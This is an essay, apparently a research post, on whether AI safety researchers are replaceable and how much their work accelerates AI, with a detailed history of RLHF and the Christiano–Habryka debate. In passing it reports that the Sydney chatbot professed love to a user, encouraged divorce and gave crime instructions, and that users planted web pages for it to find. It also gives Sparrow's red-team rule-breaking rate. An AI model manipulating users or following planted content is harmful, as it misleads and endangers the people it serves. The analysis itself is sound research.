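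The results for specialised workers are mixed. In the 2022 version of *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining reported that when a high-skilled or specialised worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less. This suggests those colleagues had depended on the lost skills and could not supply them. In the 2024 version, they found the same pattern for managers and for workers in the most highly skilled occupations. But when they ranked occupations by how much pay rises with experience, a measure of specialisation, only deaths in the middle group had a clear long-run effect on colleagues' pay. Estimated replacement costs were about twice as high where few people in the local labour market did the same work, though the effects on hiring showed no consistent pattern.

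Some differences between a frontier lab and these firms make the lab's staff easier to replace, and others make them harder to replace. The average firm in the study had 14 employees, half the firms were in manufacturing, and the typical worker had trained as an apprentice. The effects were strongest at the smallest firms, and a lab with hundreds of researchers can move someone from another team. But few people can design a large training run. Many of them live around San Francisco, so a lab there may find a replacement more easily than the rarity of the skill suggests.

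The study is also a better guide to quitting than to turning down an offer. An employee who leaves after nine years at a firm, the average in the study, takes away knowledge that no applicant has. When a candidate declines an offer from OpenAI, the company loses no such knowledge and can turn to the next candidate while the post is still open. The estimate of half a year of lost work is therefore probably too high for most candidates who decline a job, though it might be too low for a researcher who leaves in the middle of a project that only they understand.

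### When computing power is the limit

AI research also needs chips to run experiments. If a lab is short of chips, an additional researcher may mostly take computing time away from colleagues. How much the lab gains then depends on how well researchers can make up for the shortage, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek could substitute computing power for staff between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. An elasticity above 1 means labs can easily use one in place of the other, while an elasticity of zero means they need the two in fixed proportions.

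Whitfill and Wu's simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58, because computing power became far cheaper relative to staff and labs bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their costs rose. Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. Under this assumption, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

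The difference greatly affects how much extra researchers add. If staff account for a third of a lab's research costs and the lab doubles its researchers without buying more chips, its research effort rises by about 30% with an elasticity of 2.58, but not at all with an elasticity of zero.

This elasticity is not the elasticity of labour demand, but it helps to determine it. When researchers' pay falls, a lab uses more people and less computing power for each project, and it also does more research because research has become cheaper. If labour is a third of costs and labs do 1% more research when its cost falls by 1%, the standard formula for labour demand is:

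*d* = (2/3 × elasticity of substitution) + (1/3 × 1)

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, with the second rounded to zero, then give demand elasticities of about 2.05 and 0.33. With a supply elasticity of 2, one more researcher adds about half a job under the first estimate and a seventh of a job under the second. These figures assume that labs can buy as many chips as they want at the going price. If the supply of chips is fixed, the same approach gives slightly under half a job under the first estimate and none under the second.

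Neither of the two estimates is reliable enough to rule out the other. They rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies. The headcounts include staff who do not do research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they used a report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every lab's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year. This is an especially serious problem for the second model, because it implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed.

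Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that when one project stops using chips, others take up most of them. In August 2026 the company tightened security on research with its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. If a researcher left and their experiments stopped, colleagues would presumably take up their share of the chips in much the same way.

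So when a lab is short of chips, adding a researcher may achieve little, but replacing one with someone better can still achieve a lot. In the earlier example of a researcher who is 20% better than the person displaced, a severe chip shortage would remove most of the 0.33 gained from extra labour, but the 0.2 gained from greater ability would remain if the better researcher gets more out of the same experiments.

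### AI systems as the replacement

If a researcher turned down a job at a lab, AI agents might do the work instead of another person. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that this figure had reached $2,400 by October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

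When given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. An engineer who monitors training runs is therefore easier to replace with an agent than one who writes that code. OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which were probably the ones they expected agents to manage.

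When agents are close substitutes for researchers, the number of jobs someone adds is a poor measure of how much they accelerate AI. If agents can do a researcher's job at a certain cost, the lab will not pay a person much more than that, but it will hire many people willing to work for less. Its demand for human labour is then very elastic, so the economic formula implies that an entrant adds almost a whole job. But the entrant mostly takes over work from agents, and the amount of research rises only by whatever the lab does with the computing power it saves.

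Agents have also begun to compete with experts at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended AI research problems, with up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip per attempt. The models and experts described each experiment to the same AI coding agent, which wrote the code. They then read its report and decided what to try next, so programming skill could not affect the result. At least two experts attempted each problem, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt.

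Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that best attempt, meaning it typically reached a given score in less than half the computing time. The size of this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, had doubled about every 15 months.

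In a lab short of chips, a model that gets twice as much out of each experiment is worth as much as a second set of chips. But TasteVal assigned the models their problems, choosing ones with quick feedback and results that were easy to check. It also barred the experts from using AI to design or interpret their experiments. Real labs usually choose between a researcher who uses agents and agents with less supervision, a comparison TasteVal did not make.

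Models do less well at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that people published in four areas of computing. The agents were reasonably good at finding the broad directions that researchers pursued, but much worse at turning them into specific approaches. The benchmark scores proposals by how closely they resemble what people did, so a brilliant new idea would score badly.

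Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers had strong views that tended to agree, so everyday decisions about safety research may be harder for both people and models.

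If these results are representative, AI agents may be able to reproduce a safety researcher's spillover into capabilities sooner than the judgement behind their safety work. Product improvements often have a score that an agent can try to raise, such as the proportion of bugs that a code reviewer catches. It is much harder to check whether a safety project addresses a danger that future models will pose. This difference would support a researcher's claim that their effect on capabilities is replaceable but their safety work is not. The claim is weaker when the spillover comes from the same judgement, for example when someone's choice of safety problem leads to a new way of training models.

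### Easier to replace, or harder

AI assistance seems to have sped up research at one lab considerably. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A few days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

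If rivals are speeding up too, one researcher's early result should give their lab a shorter lead. A month of work for the rest of the field would take about two weeks at double the pace. On this view, researchers are becoming easier to replace, because AI agents can quickly try the ideas a missing researcher would have tried.

The opposite view is that agents make the people who direct them more important. OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents produced. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the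 main bottlenecks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that a lab could do with unlimited computing power while AI can perform only some of the tasks:

maximum research = *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *L* is the amount of human labour, *α* is the proportion of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* is how easily one research task can substitute for another, which is less than 1 in this model. If *σ* is 0.5, the formula becomes *L* / (1 − *α*)². When AI can do half the tasks, the lab can achieve at most what four times as many people could without AI. When it can do 90% of them, the maximum is what a hundred times as many people could achieve. Each extra person then raises the maximum by as much as a hundred extra people would without AI.

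Real labs have limited computing power, so they may be nowhere near that maximum. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how research can run short of human labour, or of chips for experiments, training or running the agents. If chips are the tightest limit, freeing people from routine work does not make each person's contribution anywhere near a hundred times larger.

People's importance may also stop rising. Once AI can do every task, including choosing the problems, the maximum disappears from the model and a person adds no more than another equally capable agent. Researchers could therefore become much more important for a few years and then hardly affect the pace of progress. The benchmarks suggest that labs are still in the earlier period, since agents are weakest at choosing problems and approaches. But the three-month doubling time in TasteVal is a reason to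 doubt that this period will last long.

People who direct agents have a large effect but may still be replaceable, because anyone else in the same post would have the same agents. In the earlier example, the researcher's direct effect is 1.2 units and the net gain is 0.53, about 44% of the direct effect. If agents multiply the output of both the researcher and the replacement by ten, the direct effect rises to 12 units and the net gain to about 5.3. Replaceability still removes 56% of the direct effect, but the remaining acceleration is ten times as large.

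## Whether the result would have been found anyway: the case of RLHF

Replacing a researcher is different from replacing what the researcher discovers. If Paul Christiano had turned down OpenAI in 2017, the company could probably have hired another capable person within months. But that person might have spent the next four years on video games or robots instead of RLHF, the method of training AI on people's judgements that Christiano helped develop there. A university group might then have published the method.

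Without its discoverer, a discovery usually comes later. Bringing it forward is an effect, so the quantity to estimate is the delay. People who say that someone else would have found a result seldom mean at the same time. Almost every useful invention would have come eventually, and if that were enough to cancel its effect, nobody would ever have accelerated anything.

### How long a result would have waited

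Suppose a technique makes AI progress faster by a proportion *s*, and that without its discoverers it would have arrived after a further delay *D*. By the end of the delay, a world that had the technique all along is ahead by *s* × *D*. The other world then covers that ground at the faster pace, so the acceleration is:

*D* × *s* / (1 + *s*)

A technique that makes progress 1% faster and would otherwise have come two years later brings AI forward by about a week. With a delay of one month instead, the acceleration is about seven hours. In this model, the acceleration can never exceed the delay. But an early discovery might have lasting effects that the model leaves out, such as drawing new companies into the field.

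The sociologist Robert Merton thought that delays were usually short. As Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books*, Merton argued that simultaneous discovery is the rule, and that when only one person makes a discovery, it is usually because they finished before others who were working toward it.

The data suggest that this is true of some discoveries but not most. *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy's research review on New Things Under the Sun, describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists. About 63% had been beaten to publication at least once, but the answers imply a risk of only about 2.5% per project. In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, separate teams worked out the structure of the same protein at about the same time in 2.9% of cases. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will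 have published it after 20 years.

Important ideas attract more people, though. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance of discovery is 10%, the chance that an idea is still undiscovered after 20 years falls to 12%. The ideas most likely to remain undiscovered for a long time are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are found, because few people are looking for them.

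The deaths of leading scientists provide another kind of evidence. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the 8.6% rise represented more papers than the 20.7% fall, and total output rose slightly if it changed at all. But the outsiders' extra papers took about five years to fully make up for the collaborators' missing ones.

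The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work. A field can therefore recover its output without producing the results the missing person would have produced, and what it produces instead may be better. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure, and frontier AI is structured differently, with a few large teams and expensive equipment. Five years would also be a very long delay in AI.

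### How OpenAI developed RLHF

RLHF is useful when people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for producing one. In the version used for language models, it has three steps:

1. The model gives several answers to the same request, and a person picks the best.
2. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score.
3. They train the first model by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

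If the reward model gives answers *a* and *b* the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the predicted chance that a person prefers *a* is:

*e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. In the third step, researchers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour. Otherwise the model could learn to produce strange answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly because they are unlike any it was trained on.

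Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues published the result in 2017 as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper with DeepMind. People compared one- to two-second video clips of software playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from comparisons that took people about an hour.

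The paper presented the method as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to specify, and linked that difficulty to concerns about misaligned AI. Christiano and colleagues cited more than a decade of earlier research on learning from human ratings, rankings or preferences, and wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

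RLHF took longer to work on language models. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then built a larger team, which published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). With 5,000 human comparisons, the team trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising went less well, as the model mostly copied whole sentences and people preferred the first three sentences of the article to its summaries.

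That same month, researchers in Germany and Israel published a very similar result, working outside the AI companies and without OpenAI's safety motive. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train summarising systems, which people rated above the best existing ones. But they worked on one task with a small set of existing ratings, while Ziegler and colleagues worked on several tasks and retrained large language models. Without OpenAI's work, there would have been almost no delay in the idea of learning a reward for summaries, but a method that could improve a general-purpose chatbot could still have taken years longer.

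Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team's next paper, improved the method enough that Christiano thought it looked ready for use in products. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that work. Christiano left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022.

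### Christiano's defence

Two months later, Christiano defended having worked on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper problems that would arise if it worked. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could study those problems and build more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

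Critics replied that RLHF had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had hastened dangerous systems. Christiano gave three reasons to think this effect was small:

- RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems.
- As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that other people would develop it.
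- Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of total progress.

The last point is a reasonable starting guess for safety research as a whole. If safety researchers are 3% of the field and each contributes a third as much to capabilities as other researchers do, they account for about 1% of progress, and a year of their work would bring AI forward by about four days. But an average is a poor guide to any one project if most projects contribute almost nothing and a few contribute a great deal. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn the presumption.

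In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought it had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also wrote that this was in some sense a big acceleration, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant.

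### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was baffled that anyone could call RLHF unimportant to profits just after ChatGPT's success. He argued in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

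Christiano disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already much better than GPT-3, but few people had noticed because OpenAI had mainly offered it to developers. ChatGPT was a free assistant that anyone could talk to. Christiano thought it would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

OpenAI's earlier models allowed a rough test of how much reinforcement learning added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on the model's own most highly rated answers. For text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who used the models most days noticed a much bigger jump between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another ran small Turing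 tests with text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, but thought on the day ChatGPT came out that it was clearly better at conversation.

These comparisons measure only part of what human feedback contributed. OpenAI had already used people's ratings to choose training examples for text-davinci-002, so that model was not trained purely by imitation. The two models may also have differed in other ways OpenAI had not disclosed. The modest gap between them is good evidence that the reinforcement-learning step added little to the quality of typical answers, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have done without any human feedback.

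OpenAI's summarisation research had found a larger difference. People preferred the summaries of a model trained with human feedback to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the Reddit summaries. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their two larger models. The imitation model had also learned from summaries that ordinary users wrote quickly under their own posts, whereas Christiano's claim was about copying good conversations, which a company could pay skilled people to write.

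In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to provide the missing test of what a company could build without RLHF. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The Road to AI We Can Trust* that it had declared its love for a user, encouraged people to divorce and told them how to commit crimes. ChatGPT rarely did such things unless people tricked it. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had rushed out a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4, after training it on sample conversations without RLHF. Habryka saw Sydney as the result of using the next best method, and called the product "economically unviable".

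One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA chatbot did, although their developers had not used RLHF either. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with more imitation training and no RLHF, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

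Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's best answers modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. This would explain why text-davinci-003 seemed only slightly better in ordinary use while Sydney was so much worse in public. It would also make RLHF more commercially important than comparisons of typical answers suggest, because a large company may refuse to release a chatbot that occasionally threatens its users. But Sydney was a single, hurried product that differed from ChatGPT in several ways, so nobody could tell how much of its bad behavior came from the lack of RLHF.

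### Who else was building it

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, others might have developed it in time. Habryka doubted this because nobody had rushed to do so. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years. He also wrote that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, and he discounted it because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

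DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF two months before ChatGPT came out. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats. People who were asked to make Sparrow break the rules succeeded 8% of the time. People also preferred Sparrow to versions that DeepMind had trained by imitation alone. So OpenAI and Anthropic were not the only labs with a working system, but Sparrow is hardly an independent discovery. The paper's last author, Geoffrey Irving, had led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models, and DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper.

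Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with several other recent chatbots. Anthropic's assistant used RLHF, while SeeKeR, BlenderBot 3 and Google's LaMDA used no reinforcement learning. Every chatbot in the comparison that used RLHF therefore came from a lab where some of the method's original developers had gone to work.

This pattern supports Habryka, but less strongly than it might seem. OpenAI published its method in 2017, 2019 and 2020. After that, nobody had any reason to invent it independently, and a lab that wanted it could read the papers or hire the people who wrote them. All research on rediscovery has this problem, because the people most able to repeat a discovery usually hear about it before they could make it themselves. The best evidence therefore comes from before publication or close to it. The earlier research on human preferences and Böhm and colleagues' work on summaries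 both suggest that somebody would have tried the method on language models before long.

Christiano also pointed to people inside OpenAI. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano thought he would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. They disagreed about whom to count as a replacement. Other safety researchers can replace one who abstains, but if the whole safety community might have abstained, the replacements have to come from outside it.

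### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He argued that if one product deserved that much credit, so did GPT-3, Google's decisions, good chips and many other things, and the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment. But one commenter noted that effects do not have to add up to the whole. If a company would have failed had either of its two founders been missing, each founder made the whole difference. Christiano later pointed out that what adds up across independent causes is their variance rather than the size of their effects, so if AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

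Habryka then explained that his total of $200–500 billion covered all AI spending in 2023, including spending inside Google and Microsoft. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised a total that large by $10 billion, or 2–5%. Another commenter thought the total was too high. The commenter calculated that if four technology companies spent $50 billion each, each could pay for about 55,000 AI staff and their equipment, a quarter to a half of its workforce, and guessed that the big companies would spend about $50 billion between them. An extra $10 billion would be a fifth of that, so the percentage depends heavily on what counts as AI investment.

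Christiano estimated that a 2–5% increase in spending could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, forward by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he expected it to save less than one week. If progress rose in proportion to spending, a year of 2–5% more spending would save between one and two and a half weeks, so he must have assumed diminishing returns. Overall, he estimated that simply not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

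Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought money that followed ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies, and worried most about the number of companies it would bring into the field.

Christiano thought that by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before, the public would have noticed how good language models had become. GPT-4 appeared about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by only 15 weeks, the formula for delay implies that the excitement must have made progress 7–36% faster to save one to four weeks. It would have had to more than double the pace to save eight weeks, and it could not have saved 16. Habryka's range therefore makes sense only if the excitement would otherwise have come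 much later, or if ChatGPT changed the race in ways that GPT-4 would not have.

Part of the gap between "a few days" and "16 weeks" exists because the estimates cover different things, and none of them is for RLHF alone. Habryka thought RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks, before accounting for the possibility that others would have developed it. Christiano thought imitation would have done almost as well, which would make RLHF responsible for only a small part of his one to four weeks. His estimate of a few days covered only his own work, including work on early language models, while the estimates in weeks were for a product that many people built.

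The remaining disagreement is mostly about how history works. Christiano said he tends to think fundamentals, such as how good the models are, matter more, while Habryka sees events as more contingent and random. Evidence about one chatbot can't easily settle this.

### Important for safety, inevitable for products

Habryka accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency. He recalled that people working on it had told him their work made a real difference and might well not happen without them. Once RLHF turned out to be commercially valuable, they argued that others would have developed it anyway, which implies that its safety benefits would have come without them too.

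Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped. He thought developing it early was valuable because safety researchers could then start on the next problem. He added that OpenAI's team had worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially", and that others would have developed it by the time it mattered commercially.

This answer is consistent only if others would have found the method before it became profitable. Suppose OpenAI's team had a usable method in 2020 and others would have had one by late 2022, when chatbots were about to become big business. Safety researchers would have gained two years to study and improve the method, while the industry would have gained almost nothing. But if nobody else would have had it until 2024, safety researchers would have gained four years and the industry two.

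Habryka also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had argued that a lack of RLHF could not be holding back commercial AI, because if it were, people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. But that neglect would also have made the work harder to replace. If few people outside the safety community saw the value of RLHF, then few were about to develop it, and the delay without OpenAI's team would have been longer.

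The safety benefits were also smaller than Christiano had hoped. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as debate, to start giving interesting results with a small version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Most follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models. He thought this was the best argument against the impact of early RLHF research, since safety researchers could have worked on something else while other people developed the method, and still had it in time for the follow-up work.

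Christiano thought the strongest argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped OpenAI to train language models in the first place, which concerned him more than RLHF. Irving's team, for example, had built much of the infrastructure for working with large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. That kind of contribution is easy to miss in the published method, and it is even harder to estimate how much longer progress would have taken without it.

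### When the market is already looking

OpenAI's code reviewer began as research on how people can check AI-written code and became a product in a very different market. By 2025 companies were competing hard to sell coding tools, and any of them could see the value of catching more bugs. Suppose the reviewer made AI progress half a per cent faster. It then brought AI forward by less than four hours if a rival would have built an equally good one within a month, or by nearly three days if that would have taken 18 months.

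In 2017, RLHF was closer to an idea whose importance becomes clear only later. Few researchers thought it practical, and its largest commercial effect came five years later, in a kind of product that hardly anyone was trying to build in 2017. Safety researchers can often foresee a spillover that companies already want, but someone else would usually have found it anyway. They are least likely to foresee the spillovers that others would have taken longest to find.

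## When a small effect can be left out

A spillover from safety research adds little to the pace of AI if rivals were already close to finding it. But other people might also have produced much of the safety benefit, so someone who leaves out the spillover when considering a safety job must also discount the benefit for the comparison to be fair.

Let *B* be the safety benefit of a researcher's work and *H* the harm from the acceleration it causes, before allowing for what anyone else would have done. Let *rB* be the share of the benefit that would have happened anyway, and *rH* the share of the harm. The net value of the work is:

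*B*(1 − *rB*) − *H*(1 − *rH*)

*B* and *H* have to be in the same units, such as changes in the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

### The same discount on both sides

If both shares equal *r*, the net value is (*B* − *H*)(1 − *r*). For any *r* below 1, the discount shrinks the total but can't turn a loss into a gain. With *B* = 3 and *H* = 4, the researcher does 1 unit of net harm before any discount, and still does 0.01 units if 99% of everything would have happened anyway. Only unequal shares can change the sign:

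| Share of benefit that would have happened anyway (*rB*) | Share of harm that would have happened anyway (*rH*) | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | +2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −2.9 |

When the harm is larger than the benefit, the replaceability argument also requires the spillover to be more replaceable than the safety benefit. The difference doesn't have to be huge. If half of the benefit in this example would have happened anyway, the job does net good as long as more than 62.5% of the harm would also have happened anyway.

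An equal discount can still matter if the job also brings a benefit that nobody else would have supplied, such as donations like Sophie's in MacAskill's example. Suppose the job's direct effects add up to −1 and the researcher's donations do 0.7 units of good. Without any discount, the total is −1 + 0.7, or −0.3. If half of the direct effects would have happened anyway, the total becomes −0.5 + 0.7, or +0.2. The donations then justify the job, even though the safety work still does more harm than good.

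Either share can also be above 1. 80,000 Hours points out that taking a useful job makes things worse if your replacement would have done it better. Safety researchers who say their replacement would have sped up AI more than they do are claiming that *rH* is above 1. If *rH* were 1.1, the 4 units of harm would become a gain of 0.4.

### Whether spillover is easier to replace

*rH* is probably higher than *rB*, because few people have the skills and motivation for safety research, while companies will pay almost anyone who can make their products better. Christiano adds that research has diminishing returns when many people work on it. In a crowded field, a new researcher's ideas are more likely to overlap with someone else's.

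These reasons concern what other teams would have done. They have little to do with whether the lab could have filled the post, although that is what people usually have in mind when they call themselves replaceable. Suppose a substitute in the same post would have produced a share *c* of both the safety benefit and the spillover. Other teams would have produced a share *m* of the remaining spillover, but none of the remaining safety benefit. The net value is then:

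(1 − *c*) × (*B* − *H*(1 − *m*))

The substitute's share *c* affects only the size of the result. With *B* = 3 and *H* = 4, the job does good if *m* = 0.8 and harm if *m* = 0.1, however easily the lab could have hired someone else. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, which is a sensible way to estimate *c*. But a researcher can't learn from this what rival teams are about to discover.

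The result depends on the substitute producing equal shares of the researcher's safety benefit and of the spillover that speeds up AI development. If the next candidate would have built the same product but cared less about making it safe, the choice of whom to hire does affect whether the net effect is positive or negative, because the lab could replace the spillover more easily than the safety benefit.

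Commercial demand makes a spillover replaceable only once companies know they want it, and in 2017 they did not yet know they wanted RLHF. A spillover that comes from the same rare judgement as the safety work is no easier to replace than the safety work itself.

AI could raise *rB* as well. People sometimes say that research on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, makes less difference than alignment research because aligned AI systems could do it later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* replies that OpenAI's alignment team mainly plans to hand alignment research to AI too, and that Anthropic's plans partly rely on this. Anyone who discounts one kind of research because AI will do it should therefore discount the other, and one commenter already discounted both.

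*rB* may still be well below 1, because safety work that AI does after a dangerous system has escaped is too late to count, and people first need AI systems that they can trust with the work. Research that makes it safe to delegate is therefore harder to replace than research that AI could do afterwards. Agents may still raise *rH* sooner than *rB* because they are weak at choosing research problems, but a researcher can't assume that AI will replace their spillover without also replacing some of their safety work.

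### A small share of something large

Suppose a researcher's spillover would have brought AI forward by a day if nobody else had been working on anything similar, but 99% of that acceleration would have happened anyway. The researcher then accelerates AI by only about 14 minutes. But if each day of acceleration raises the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million, those 14 minutes cause about 80 deaths in expectation, since around 8 billion people are alive.

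A rough estimate can leave out the 80 lives lost to the spillover if the researcher's safety work saves far more than that. If the work saves 8,000 lives in expectation, the spillover is only 1% of the benefit, but if it saves 100, the spillover cancels most of the gain. Small effects also add up across researchers. If a thousand researchers each round 14 minutes of acceleration down to zero, they leave out about ten days in total.

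The harm done by a day of acceleration may depend on when it happens. Christiano, who guessed that his early work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, did not think that bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week did major harm. One of his reasons was that people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. If everything after the awakening happens in the same order, only a week earlier, the world loses a week in which little safety work was being done. Losing a week when many people are working on safety would be worse. This reasoning doesn't apply to things that follow the calendar, such as elections and university courses. If powerful AI arrives earlier, there is less time for them whichever week is lost.

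### When the share is uncertain

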